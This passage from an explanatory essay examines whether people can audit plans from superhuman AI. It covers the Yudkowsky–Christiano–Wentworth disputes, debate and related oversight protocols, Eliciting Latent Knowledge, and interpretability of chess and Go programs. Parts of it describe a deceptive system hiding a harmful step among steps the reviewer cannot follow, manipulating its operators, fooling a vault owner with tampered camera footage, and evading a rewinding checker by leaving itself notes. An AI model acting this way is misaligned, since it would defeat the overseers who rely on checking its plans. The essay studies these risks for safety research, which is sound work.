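The fourth step also sets a higher standard than an audit needs. It refers to foreseeing *all* the effects of a plan, but people only have to establish that the plan will do what they want and nothing harmful. Before a town opens a bridge, its engineers work out whether the bridge will carry the traffic, without predicting where every driver will go. Similarly, people may be able to show that an unfamiliar plan can't affect anything outside a laboratory, even if nobody can predict exactly what it will do inside. This works when people can confine or undo a plan, but it helps much less with machines that copy themselves in the open air.

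So the argument applies best to plans that are new, act on the whole world and can't be reversed. Yudkowsky expects these to be the plans that matter, because a cautious developer who uses AI only for modest tasks won't stop a reckless one. Others doubt this. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* gives eight team members' views on the 2022 list. According to a comment from the team, most members would give a low probability to the claim that a small group must take a single decisive action. If they are right, people could refuse the plans they can't check and still benefit greatly from the rest.

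Rohin Shah, who now leads work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, gave examples of modest but useful tasks in his discussion with Yudkowsky. One was having an AI assistant search for inputs that make another AI system behave badly. People could easily check its answers by running each input and looking at the result. Yudkowsky replied that better tools for examining AI systems would provide stronger evidence that the systems were dangerous, without giving anyone a way to make them safe.

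### Honest and deceptive systems

None of the five steps requires the system to intend to deceive anyone. An honest system can recommend a harmful plan because it has misunderstood the goal or made a wrong prediction, and the plan may be too complicated for people to notice the mistake. But the system is not trying to hide its mistakes from the reviewer. If she asks who might be hurt, it will tell her what it expects.

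A reviewer might understand 900 steps of a 1,000-step plan well enough to spot a harmful one. If one step is harmful because of an honest mistake, and the mistake is equally likely to be in any step, she has a 90% chance of finding it. Her real chance is probably lower, since even an honest system is likely to make more mistakes in the steps that are unfamiliar to her. But a system that is trying to get a harmful step past her will put it among the 100 she doesn't understand, and her chance falls to zero.

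Shah's argument for displaying plans applies best to an honest system. He argued that a displayed plan could cause human extinction only if it were so complicated that the people carrying it out didn't realise where it was leading. He concluded that displaying plans means a system must be more intelligent before it becomes that dangerous, but doesn't solve the problem. A deceptive system can weaken this protection by choosing plans whose purpose is hard to recognise. Yudkowsky's fourth step relies partly on this possibility. He defends the step by comparing the system to an unfriendly person who is as clever as the reviewer and is trying to fool her.

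A system can produce misleading plans without intending to deceive. If developers select plans because reviewers approve of them, they also favour plans with mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a planner that might avoid this because it would only solve problems about hypothetical situations, without trying to affect its actual readers. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea made sense and that such a planner might be noticeably less dangerous, but he doubted that training would reliably produce one. He also warned that a plan that would corrupt its readers in the hypothetical situation might corrupt its real readers too.

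Ngo then asked about a system that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing tiny machines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time working out how to kill its operators.

How worrying this is depends on how likely a system is to have harmful goals. Yudkowsky expects such goals by default. Shah told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he knows of no particularly compelling argument for that view, although he finds it plausible enough to justify a lot of work on prevention. The reviewer with the 1,000-step plan has to decide before anyone settles the question. If she can't tell which kind of system wrote the plan, she doesn't know whether her chance of finding the harmful step is 90% or zero.

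## The case that a weaker checker can be enough

A reviewer who can't find the harmful step in a 1,000-step plan might recognise it at once if somebody pointed to it. Paul Christiano thinks this kind of gap between finding something and recognising it is very common. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list, he called the claim that people couldn't verify an AI system's plan for a pivotal act "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He wrote that in nearly every field of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. He added that this point isn't central to his own hopes for AI safety.

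### Is checking easier than finding?

Christiano gave some examples from fields he had worked in and a few from fields he hadn't. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea that she would never have had. It is much easier for physicists to confirm that general relativity explains their observations than it would have been to invent the theory. Judging a program is easier than writing it, at least for someone who can use the program, ask its author to explain it and demand good tests. A buyer can find out whether a quantum computer works by running problems on it.

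Running a quantum computer is a test, though, and people can't safely test a plan that might kill them. Christiano thought evaluating a design and manufacturing process was almost certainly also easier than coming up with one. Such an evaluation is closer to an audit, but he said he had less first-hand experience of it.

John Wentworth thinks Christiano is badly wrong about this. He argues that in most fields the hard part is knowing what to ask, and that people who lack the expertise to do the work don't know what to ask about it either. For example, he has often ended up with a sore neck because his chair and screen made him hold his head at an awkward angle, which he hadn't noticed while he was working. He believes that most things in his house have flaws like this, and that manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers overlook. He and Christiano also argued at length about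 single-hose portable air conditioners, which blow indoor air out of the window, so warm air leaks in elsewhere to replace it. A buyer who holds her hand in front of the vent feels only the cold air and can miss the warm air leaking in.

One reader objected that this shows only that checking is hard. The buyer may miss a flaw in her fridge, but building a better one would be harder still. Wentworth has said that a single case would be enough for his argument. If people's survival depends on one property of an AI system and they can't verify it, being able to verify all the others doesn't help them much.

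He also gave a mathematical counterexample. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Christiano replied by comparing this to checking the height of a pile of sand. If he asks for a pile more than six inches high and gets one of 6.0000001 inches, he would need very precise instruments to check it, but he can ask for a higher pile instead. Likewise, a reviewer can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop. This rule has the same drawback as MONA when applied to plans, since the reviewer also sends back good plans whose merits she can't see.

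Wentworth thought the rule would fail against an adversary, who would look for a program that the reviewer wrongly believes she understands. Experts make such mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error.

Christiano replied that somebody else can look for the error. It is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but once someone describes a hole, it is usually easy to confirm. Kempe's proof fits this pattern, since mathematicians, including Kempe, acknowledged the error once Heawood showed it to them. Christiano expects people to use AI systems to find the holes. He asked for an example of a hole that would be hard to confirm even after someone explained it. Wentworth said that people would rarely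 notice such cases even if they were common. He cited juries as indirect evidence, since they are notoriously unreliable even though each side has a lawyer to point out flaws in the other's case. Another reader doubted that juries are unreliable mainly because jurors can't follow the lawyers' arguments.

Confirming one hole also doesn't show there are no others. If an AI system stops reporting holes, people don't know whether it has found them all or has missed or concealed some.

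Whether a weaker checker is enough probably varies by field. In a 2025 essay on having AI systems do safety research, Joe Carlsmith is optimistic about work that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He is more worried about conceptual work, which people check mainly by thinking about the arguments. He would automate the checkable research first and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest. He also notes that people judging a colleague's work often have good evidence, beyond the work itself, that she was trying to get it right. They may not have such evidence about an AI system.

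### Short proofs and long strategies

Computer scientists have a precise way to distinguish finding an answer from checking one. They call an amount of work *polynomial* if it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n², and *exponential* if it grows like 2ⁿ. For a problem of size 50, n² is 2,500 and 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁵. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with polynomial work. The class NP contains those where every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check with polynomial work.

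Suppose a saleswoman asks whether she can visit 50 towns by driving less than 2,000 kilometres. If she can, a route shorter than that proves it, and she can check the route by adding up 50 distances. Finding such a route may be far harder. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly, although nobody has proved it.

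Wentworth pointed out that this doesn't support a general claim about checking. Computer scientists define NP to include only problems with easily checked answers. Even the saleswoman can't easily check a "no", because nobody knows of a short proof that would always convince her that no route is short enough. One of Wentworth's readers pointed out that an auditor needs this kind of "no" when she asks whether a plan contains anything harmful. The reader added that it might be even harder to check whether some actions are the first half of a plan to take over the world.

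Strategies are among the harder things to check. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins a chess position takes exponential time when the board can be of any size. Nobody knows of short proofs for the answers. A winning strategy would be a proof, but a strategy that covers ten moves by the opponent, with 30 possibilities each time, contains 30¹⁰ (about 5.9 × 10¹⁴) lines of play. At one line a minute, a person would need more than a billion years to read them.

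Plans can also be too long to check, even without an opponent. In 1994 Tom Bylander studied classical planning, in which the planner knows the starting situation and the exact effects of every action. He showed that deciding whether a plan exists is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and probably much more. Even the shortest plan may be exponentially long. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs one at a time, 64 discs take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ moves. Each move is easy to check, but reading the whole plan at one move per second would take about 585 billion years.

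These results show that a correct answer isn't guaranteed to have a short proof. But they describe the hardest cases as problems grow, so some chess positions and plans may still be easy to check. A beginner can follow a checkmate in two moves, and a computer can check a short classical plan by applying each action in turn and seeing whether the goal holds at the end.

### Reading one branch

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to judge a strategy without reading it all. Two strong AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

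Suppose one system, Alice, claims that a bishop retreat wins the game, and another, Bob, denies it. Alice can't show the judge 5.9 × 10¹⁴ lines. Instead, Bob chooses one reply to the retreat, Alice answers it, and they continue for ten moves each. If Alice has a winning strategy, she has a good answer whatever Bob plays. If she doesn't, Bob can choose a reply that refutes her. The judge reads only one line and its result, but a strong opponent chose that line to be the most damaging to Alice's claim. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go, who can't evaluate their moves but can count the score at the end.

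The same method works for some problems that don't look like games. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, which is one too many. Bob asks her how many there are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. They split that half in the same way, and after about twenty rounds Alice is making a false claim about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that number.

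Irving and colleagues turn this into a theorem. A judge working alone in polynomial time can settle the problems in P. If one system can show her an answer to check, she can settle those in NP. Each further round of argument extends the range of problems she can settle, and with a polynomial number of rounds, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. This includes working out perfect play in games with a reasonable limit on the number of moves. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's version of chess has no such limit, so the theorem isn't known to cover it.

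The theorem assumes that both systems argue perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies a fixed rule without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity theory an analogy, and say that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. That condition may hold in some subjects and not in others. If Bob misses the move that refutes Alice, the judge will miss it too.

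In the one experiment in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. Its accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two systems arguing for different digits chose the pixels. Human judges may favour what they already believe, or lose track of a long argument even when they can follow each step. Trials with real judges have had mixed results, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

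For a long plan, the debaters would show the judge only the disputed parts. If Bob proposed a hundred-page plan with a disastrous step on page 70, Alice could show the judge that step and explain the danger. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little a judge has to read. One debater writes out every step of a calculation, the other gives the location of a step he says is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step and the values it uses. For a calculation with about a million elementary steps, the judge has to read 23 bits, 20 of which give the location. The proof again assumes that the debaters are all-powerful, so the second debater can always find the wrong step.

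### When nobody can find the flaw

Beth Barnes and Christiano tested debate in 2020 with people in place of the AI systems. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), they mostly used simple physics questions with counterintuitive answers. They found that a debater arguing for the wrong answer could sometimes build a long, complicated argument that the honest debater couldn't refute, even if she was sure it contained an error. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

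*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical example. Suppose x is the product of two enormous prime numbers. A computer can quickly show that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is lying about at least one range, but he has to guess which. Alice then divides the range he picks into ten smaller ones, and they repeat this until one number is left. Unless Bob is extraordinarily lucky, that number isn't a factor, and the judge wrongly decides for Alice.

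In this example, the judge could run the quick test for primes herself, but she has no such test for most questions about the real world.

If a judge lets Bob say, "There is a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it," the judge will reject many good arguments, because Bob could say this about any long argument. Suppose a sound argument has 100 steps, and a careful reader is 99% sure of each one. If her doubts about the steps are independent, she should be only about 37% sure of the whole argument, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. But if the judge makes Bob name the wrong step, the judge will accept many bad arguments. When one step in a hundred is wrong and Bob has to guess which, he will miss it 99% of the time.

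The result of this calculation depends on whether the doubts about the steps are independent. If all 100 steps rely on the same measurement and the reader doubts only that measurement, she can still be 99% sure of the conclusion. But if the steps could fail for different reasons, a long plan can deserve considerable doubt even when none of its steps looks suspicious.

### Writing the whole argument out

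*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscated arguments by making the debaters write out all their reasoning. If Alice claims that a range contains no factors, she has to show every step of the work that would establish it, in enough detail that people could check it all if they had the time. If a step is wrong, Bob can find it by doing the same work himself, and the judge then rules on that step.

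The honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements also stays fixed as the task grows. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues imagine an AI system that drafts a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A human overseer would read the same small number of sentences however long the contract was. They also apply the method to plans. A system would propose a plan and write an argument, possibly a very long one, that the plan will have the desired result.

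The guarantee holds only if such an argument exists and the system can produce it. It would help with a vaccination programme whose expected results follow from thousands of separate calculations about supplies, staff and infection rates. It doesn't help with a chess strategy whose full justification has 5.9 × 10¹⁴ lines, or with the unexplained values that AlphaZero's network gives to positions.

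### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper, allows shorter arguments. It also gives Bob a way to express doubt without naming the mistake.

1. Alice breaks her claim into a few smaller claims that together would establish it.
2. Bob says how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low. She then breaks that claim into smaller ones, and they repeat the process.
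4. When the claims are simple enough, a person judges the last one.

Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's errors, and Bob loses as many. Suppose she divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is wrong, and neither of them can tell which. Bob can reject her claim by saying that exactly one part is false and giving each part a 90% chance of being true. To gain many points, Alice has to pick a part where Bob's estimate is badly wrong. But the part she picks is probably true, so his 90% is close to the truth and she gains very little.

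Bob can use the same trick against an honest Alice. If her argument has 100 steps and needs all of them, he can say that exactly one is wrong and give each step a 99% chance of being right. Even if Alice knows that every step is correct, she can show only that his estimate for any one step was off by one percentage point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing. For the 100-step argument, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step can create a 100% chance that the conclusion changes. Now suppose Alice claims that most published studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supportive ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.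 Here ρ is 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study creates at most a 4% chance that the conclusion changes.

If Alice has a stable argument and knows the answer to every part of it, she can win against any Bob. If she is dishonest, Bob can win on average with not much more computing power than she uses, even when her argument is unstable and nobody can find the flaw. However, the method rejects true claims that have no stable argument. Bob's work also grows exponentially with the number of parts in each round, so Alice can't use many at once. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in its main theorem. Three other researchers found and corrected it, and joined the paper as authors.

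The same three researchers wrote a simpler version with Jonah Brown-Cohen. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob doesn't have to estimate anything. He either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of its parts at random, with odds calculated from the argument's structure. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, but fewer than half do. At least 17 of the 66 must then be false, so a random choice finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. If she says only 50 papers support her, a single error could reverse the majority, and Bob can object that her claim is too sensitive.

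If the argument continues for three levels, each with 99 parts and a ρ of 4, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim that the judge can recognise. About 290 repetitions would give him a 99% chance of catching Alice at least once, whereas checking everything would take 970,299 judgements. This guarantee covers each question separately, while the 2025 one holds only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a *black box*, meaning it can ask people questions but can't use any knowledge of how they reach their answers.

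### Checking a single system

All these methods need a second system that will argue for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) questions whether developers can count on having one. Debate assumes that the two systems are equally capable and that at least one is truthful. If they are copies of the same model, they may share a blind spot, or both may have reasons to hide the same thing.

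Chen and colleagues show how to check one untrusted system when its conclusion is *robust*, meaning that it wouldn't change if a small fraction of the answers to the questions behind it were wrong. The system commits to an answer for each question and proves mathematically that the conclusion follows from these answers. The checker then tests a random sample of the answers. If the conclusion would stay the same despite errors in 1% of the answers, it can be false only if more than 1% are wrong. In that case, a sample of 100 would miss every error at most 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 at most 5%.

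The checker has to stop the system from adjusting its answers to suit the questions it gets. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) does this by restoring a saved copy of the system before each question, so that the system can't remember the other questions. In the paper's experiment, the checker asked about 76 questions to verify calculations that used up to 67 million answers. A small image-recognition program supplied the answers, so the experiment tested the mathematics and not the reliability of human judges. The method fails if the system can leave itself notes somewhere that the checker doesn't reset.

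Robustness is a reasonable requirement for a summary of medical research, but it is much harder to meet when judging whether a plan is safe. The claim that all 1,000 steps of a plan are harmless becomes false if one step is harmful. In Brown-Cohen's terms, ρ is 1,000. Chen and colleagues suggest making judgements robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But if three people judged each step, two wrong answers out of 3,000 could still let a harmful step through. Developers could do more by changing the plan so that two or three separate safeguards would have to fail before anyone was hurt. Otherwise, the reviewer depends on a system that can find the harmful step and will report it.

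### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), from Christiano's own group, the Alignment Research Center, describes a system that has information about the danger but doesn't report it. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond by controlling a vault's doors, sensors and other machinery. The system searches for sequences of actions, predicts what the cameras will show after each one, and displays the predictions to the owner. She chooses a plan whose predicted footage shows the diamond still on its stand at the end.

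One of these plans lets a thief take the diamond and put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, so the predicted footage looks perfect. More cameras don't solve the problem, because a thorough enough search may find a plan that fools all of them. But to predict the footage correctly, the system may have to work out that the thief will come and what he will do. In that case, the information the owner needs is somewhere in the network's internal activity.

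The obvious solution is to train a second part of the system, a *reporter*, to answer questions using the information in the first part. The owner asks, "Is the diamond still in the vault?" and rewards correct answers in cases where she knows the truth. But two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One puts the network's information into words, while the other predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. They give the same answer whenever the owner can tell what happened and differ only when something has fooled her, so her rewards can't favour the first.

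Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered having other AI systems help the owner judge harder cases, as in debate. This would work if the helper could point to something she can check, such as an order for a screen of the right size. But a network may learn to predict a new kind of tampering from patterns in its data long before anyone can explain it to a person. For each method they tried for training the reporter, they could describe a situation in which the method might still produce the reporter that imitates human beliefs. The owner would then see the diamond on every camera, ask whether the diamond is safe, be told yes, and approve the plan.

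## Can the reasons of superhuman game programs be put in human terms?

The owner of the vault would be safer if somebody could explain the network's information in words she understands. Researchers have tried something similar with chess and Go programs. These programs are far stronger than any human player, so they probably contain knowledge that people lack. The result of a game also gives some independent evidence of whether a surprising move was good.

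### Long solutions with and without a short rule

A very long plan can still be easy to check. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using three pegs and never placing a disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs this takes 1,048,575 moves, but one rule produces them all. To move a stack, the player moves everything except the largest disc to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to its destination, and then moves the rest on top of it.

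The rule works for one disc. If it works for 19 discs, it must also work for 20, because the largest disc sits at the bottom and never blocks the others. A reader who follows this argument knows that the plan works without looking at any of its million moves. If a computer prints the moves, a program of a few lines can check them against the rule.

Some chess solutions have far fewer moves but are much harder to understand. An *endgame table* lists the best move in every position with few pieces. A computer finds White's wins by working backwards from checkmate.

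1. It lists all the positions with a given set of pieces and marks those in which White has already given checkmate.
2. It marks every position in which White can move to a marked position.
3. It marks every position in which Black has a move but all of Black's moves lead to marked positions.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds nothing new to mark. White can force a win from the marked positions and from no others.

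After one program builds a chess endgame table, a second can confirm that each entry agrees with the entries one move away. This gives people very good reason to trust a table that nobody could read. The seven-piece tables cover about 424 trillion positions and take up 18.4 terabytes in their most compact version. Lichess' *Op1* describes 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes) of tables for a large subset of practical eight-piece positions.

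The longest forced checkmate with seven or fewer pieces takes 549 moves. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) reports a win of 584 moves with eight pieces, which the physicist Marc Bourzutschky found. He counts only the moves until White gives checkmate or until a capture or promotion changes the pieces on the board. By this count, the seven-piece record is 517. He prefers it because easy opening steps can inflate the count of all moves to checkmate. In the 549-move win, White turns a pawn into a knight after six moves, and the difficulty begins there. Nobody has completed the eight-piece tables, so there may be longer wins.

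The chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands earlier wins of more than 200 moves no better than a beginner does. He compared playing through them to hearing the meaning of life in Estonian. Strong players have struggled even with short table wins. In the late 1970s, the US champion Walter Browne played with a queen against a computer that had a rook and used a table to defend. Most players considered the win routine, but Browne failed to achieve it within the fifty moves that the rules allow. He studied the ending and won a second attempt with no moves to spare. The grandmaster John Nunn later wrote three books on endings from his analysis of tables, so people can put parts of the tables into words.

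The rules of chess and the four steps above are also, in one sense, a short description of the 500-move wins. They fit on a few pages, and a computer can use them to regenerate the whole table. But a person can't use them to check a move without repeating an enormous computation. The computer scientist Charles Bennett called objects like this table "logically deep". Nobody has found a rule for these endings that is short, quick to apply and supported by an argument people can follow, or proved that no such rule exists.

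An auditor can't judge how hard a plan will be to check from its length alone. If somebody changed move 200 of the 549-move win to one that threw the win away, a grandmaster reading the line would probably not notice. But anyone who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi could find a wrong move anywhere in the million-move solution.

Experts can also believe a false rule. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed a defensive set-up that would let a lone knight hold out against two bishops. More than a century later, the tables showed that the bishops generally win, although capturing the knight can take 66 moves.

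### Move 37

Go has far too many positions for a complete table, so people can only examine a Go program's search and network to learn why it chose a move. The best-known case is move 37 in the second game of the March 2016 match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. AlphaGo pressed against one of Lee's stones from the fifth line. Traditional advice was to press from the fourth line, because pressing from the fifth gives the opponent too much territory along the edge.

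One of the commentators thought the move was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, said no human would play it, then decided it was beautiful. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply, and AlphaGo won the game.

According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. Part of AlphaGo had learned from human games to predict what people would do, so this figure measures how unusual the move was. Many terrible moves would have received the same figure. AlphaGo chose this one because its search found that it led to good results later in the game.

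Two games later, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also given about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and AlphaGo lost. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reported that AlphaGo made its mistake on move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at around 70%. The estimate didn't collapse until around move 87, so a reviewer who relied on it would have approved the losing move.

Lee later said that move 37 had convinced him that AlphaGo was creative. In 2017, a newer version beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". The version that beat Ke then lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games.

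Experts may also see a reason behind a surprising move when there is none. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* says that Deep Blue's play in the second game of the 1997 match so astonished Garry Kasparov that he accused IBM of cheating. Near the end of the first game, Deep Blue had made a strange rook move, and Kasparov's team concluded that the computer must have calculated extremely far ahead. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, later told the writer Nate Silver that a bug had made the program pick a move at random.

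### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it might have learned to play without anything resembling human ideas. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for such ideas in its network, using positions from 100,000 recorded human games. They used the formulas that Stockfish's programmers had written for concepts such as king safety, and added 116 concepts of their own. Each concept assigns a number to a position. For example, "has both bishops" gives 1 if the player still has both and 0 otherwise.

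For each concept, the researchers trained probes to predict this number from the network's internal activity at every layer and at many stages of training, then tested the probes on new positions. Many of the concepts were present, at least in part. Probes on an untrained network or on the raw position usually did much worse, so AlphaZero's training must have made the information easier to read. For many concepts, the big improvement came after about 32,000 of the million training steps.

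McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's value for a position from the number of pieces on each side. The weights that worked best ended up close to the piece values that beginners learn. Early in training, piece counts predicted the network's values well, while king safety and how freely the pieces could move became important later. Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, studied games between versions from different stages of training and described a similar order. He thought the earliest version misjudged the worth of its pieces, and that later ones differed mainly in how well they evaluated attacks on the king.

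An auditor could use a probe to check whether AlphaZero's network registers a threat to its king. The result would often be correct, but it wouldn't show whether the threat affected the choice of move.

The fit with human ideas also got worse in some respects as AlphaZero improved. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from the network for a while and then harder, as did its measure of the pieces' value in the later layers. The researchers also split the network's activity into recurring patterns without naming any concepts in advance. They couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers, which are closest to the choice of move.

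AlphaZero may prefer some moves to others only because of how its training happened to go. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the resulting networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply a probability nearly as high. A reviewer looking for a chess reason why one of these networks rejected the alternative might not find one.

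### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A search for known concepts can't find an idea that only AlphaZero uses. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such ideas and teach them to four of the world's best players.

They started with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one of them stronger, favoured different moves. For each position, they compared the line that AlphaZero's search preferred with weaker lines from the same search tree. They assumed that some concept explained the preference, and that it would appear in the network's activity as a list of weights, v. They looked for the v that would

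minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t ≤ T

where zₜ⁺ is the network's activity t moves into the preferred line, zₜ⁻ is its activity at the same point in a weaker line, and T is the length of the line. The product v · z gives the concept's score for a position. ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero.

Suppose the activity consisted of three numbers, (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) in the preferred line and (0.3, 0.2, 0.6) in the weaker one. A list of weights v that keeps only the first number gives scores of 0.9 and 0.3, so whatever that number measures might be the reason for the preference. In the real network, the layer the researchers mainly studied has 16,384 numbers, and a great many lists of weights would fit a single comparison, so they compared each preferred line with several weaker ones. They also reversed the inequality to allow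 for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a check on the method. The researchers found the weights for some known strategic themes, then pushed the network's activity in the direction of those weights. The network got better at puzzles on the same theme, which suggests that it uses the information the weights represent.

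Next, the researchers removed concepts that they couldn't teach to another program. This second program was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

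The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's positions than from its activity on the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters. The test can't establish that an idea is new to people. The researchers admit that a concept might pass even if it is closely related to a familiar one, such as sacrificing a piece for a long-term advantage.

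The four grandmasters were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper doesn't report which player got which score.

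| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

(The paper reports the fourth player's gain as 6 points, but its fractions work out to 9.) Altogether, the players went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

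One puzzle shows what they were learning. The grandmaster made the natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, then retreated it to e3 when Black attacked it with a pawn. This seems to give Black a free move, but the advanced pawn weakens the shelter around Black's king. In one line that follows, White gives up a queen for a knight and a bishop, which most players would consider a bad trade. The sacrifice leaves White better off if Black's pawn has advanced, but otherwise it loses. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson, and solved two of four afterwards.

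With another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed a quiet queen move that was part of the plan behind it. On a later puzzle, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move because it let Black keep an extra pawn, which AlphaZero had given up for space and active pieces. So an expert may approve a program's move without understanding the plan, and may reject another move for a reason that is sensible to a human but wrong.

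Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It included only four players, and the paper describes no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. The lesson may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. The researchers think this is less likely with players who look for such moves all the time, but they can't rule it out. The scores may also understate what the players learned, since some mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another.

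For auditing, how the researchers chose the concepts matters more than how many players they tested. They first discarded nearly all the candidate concepts, either because a weaker program couldn't learn them or because it already played the relevant positions too much like the final version. So we can't infer from the grandmasters' results what share of AlphaZero's reasons people could learn, and an auditor has to judge whatever plan she receives.

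The lessons also didn't explain the reasons in words. The method produces example positions without any written description, and the researchers say that their own descriptions may miss part of the idea. One such description, "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", wouldn't help anyone choose a move. The players learned from the examples. An auditor might learn to recognise good plans in the same way, but she would need plans that somebody had already shown to be good.

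### How Go players changed after AlphaGo

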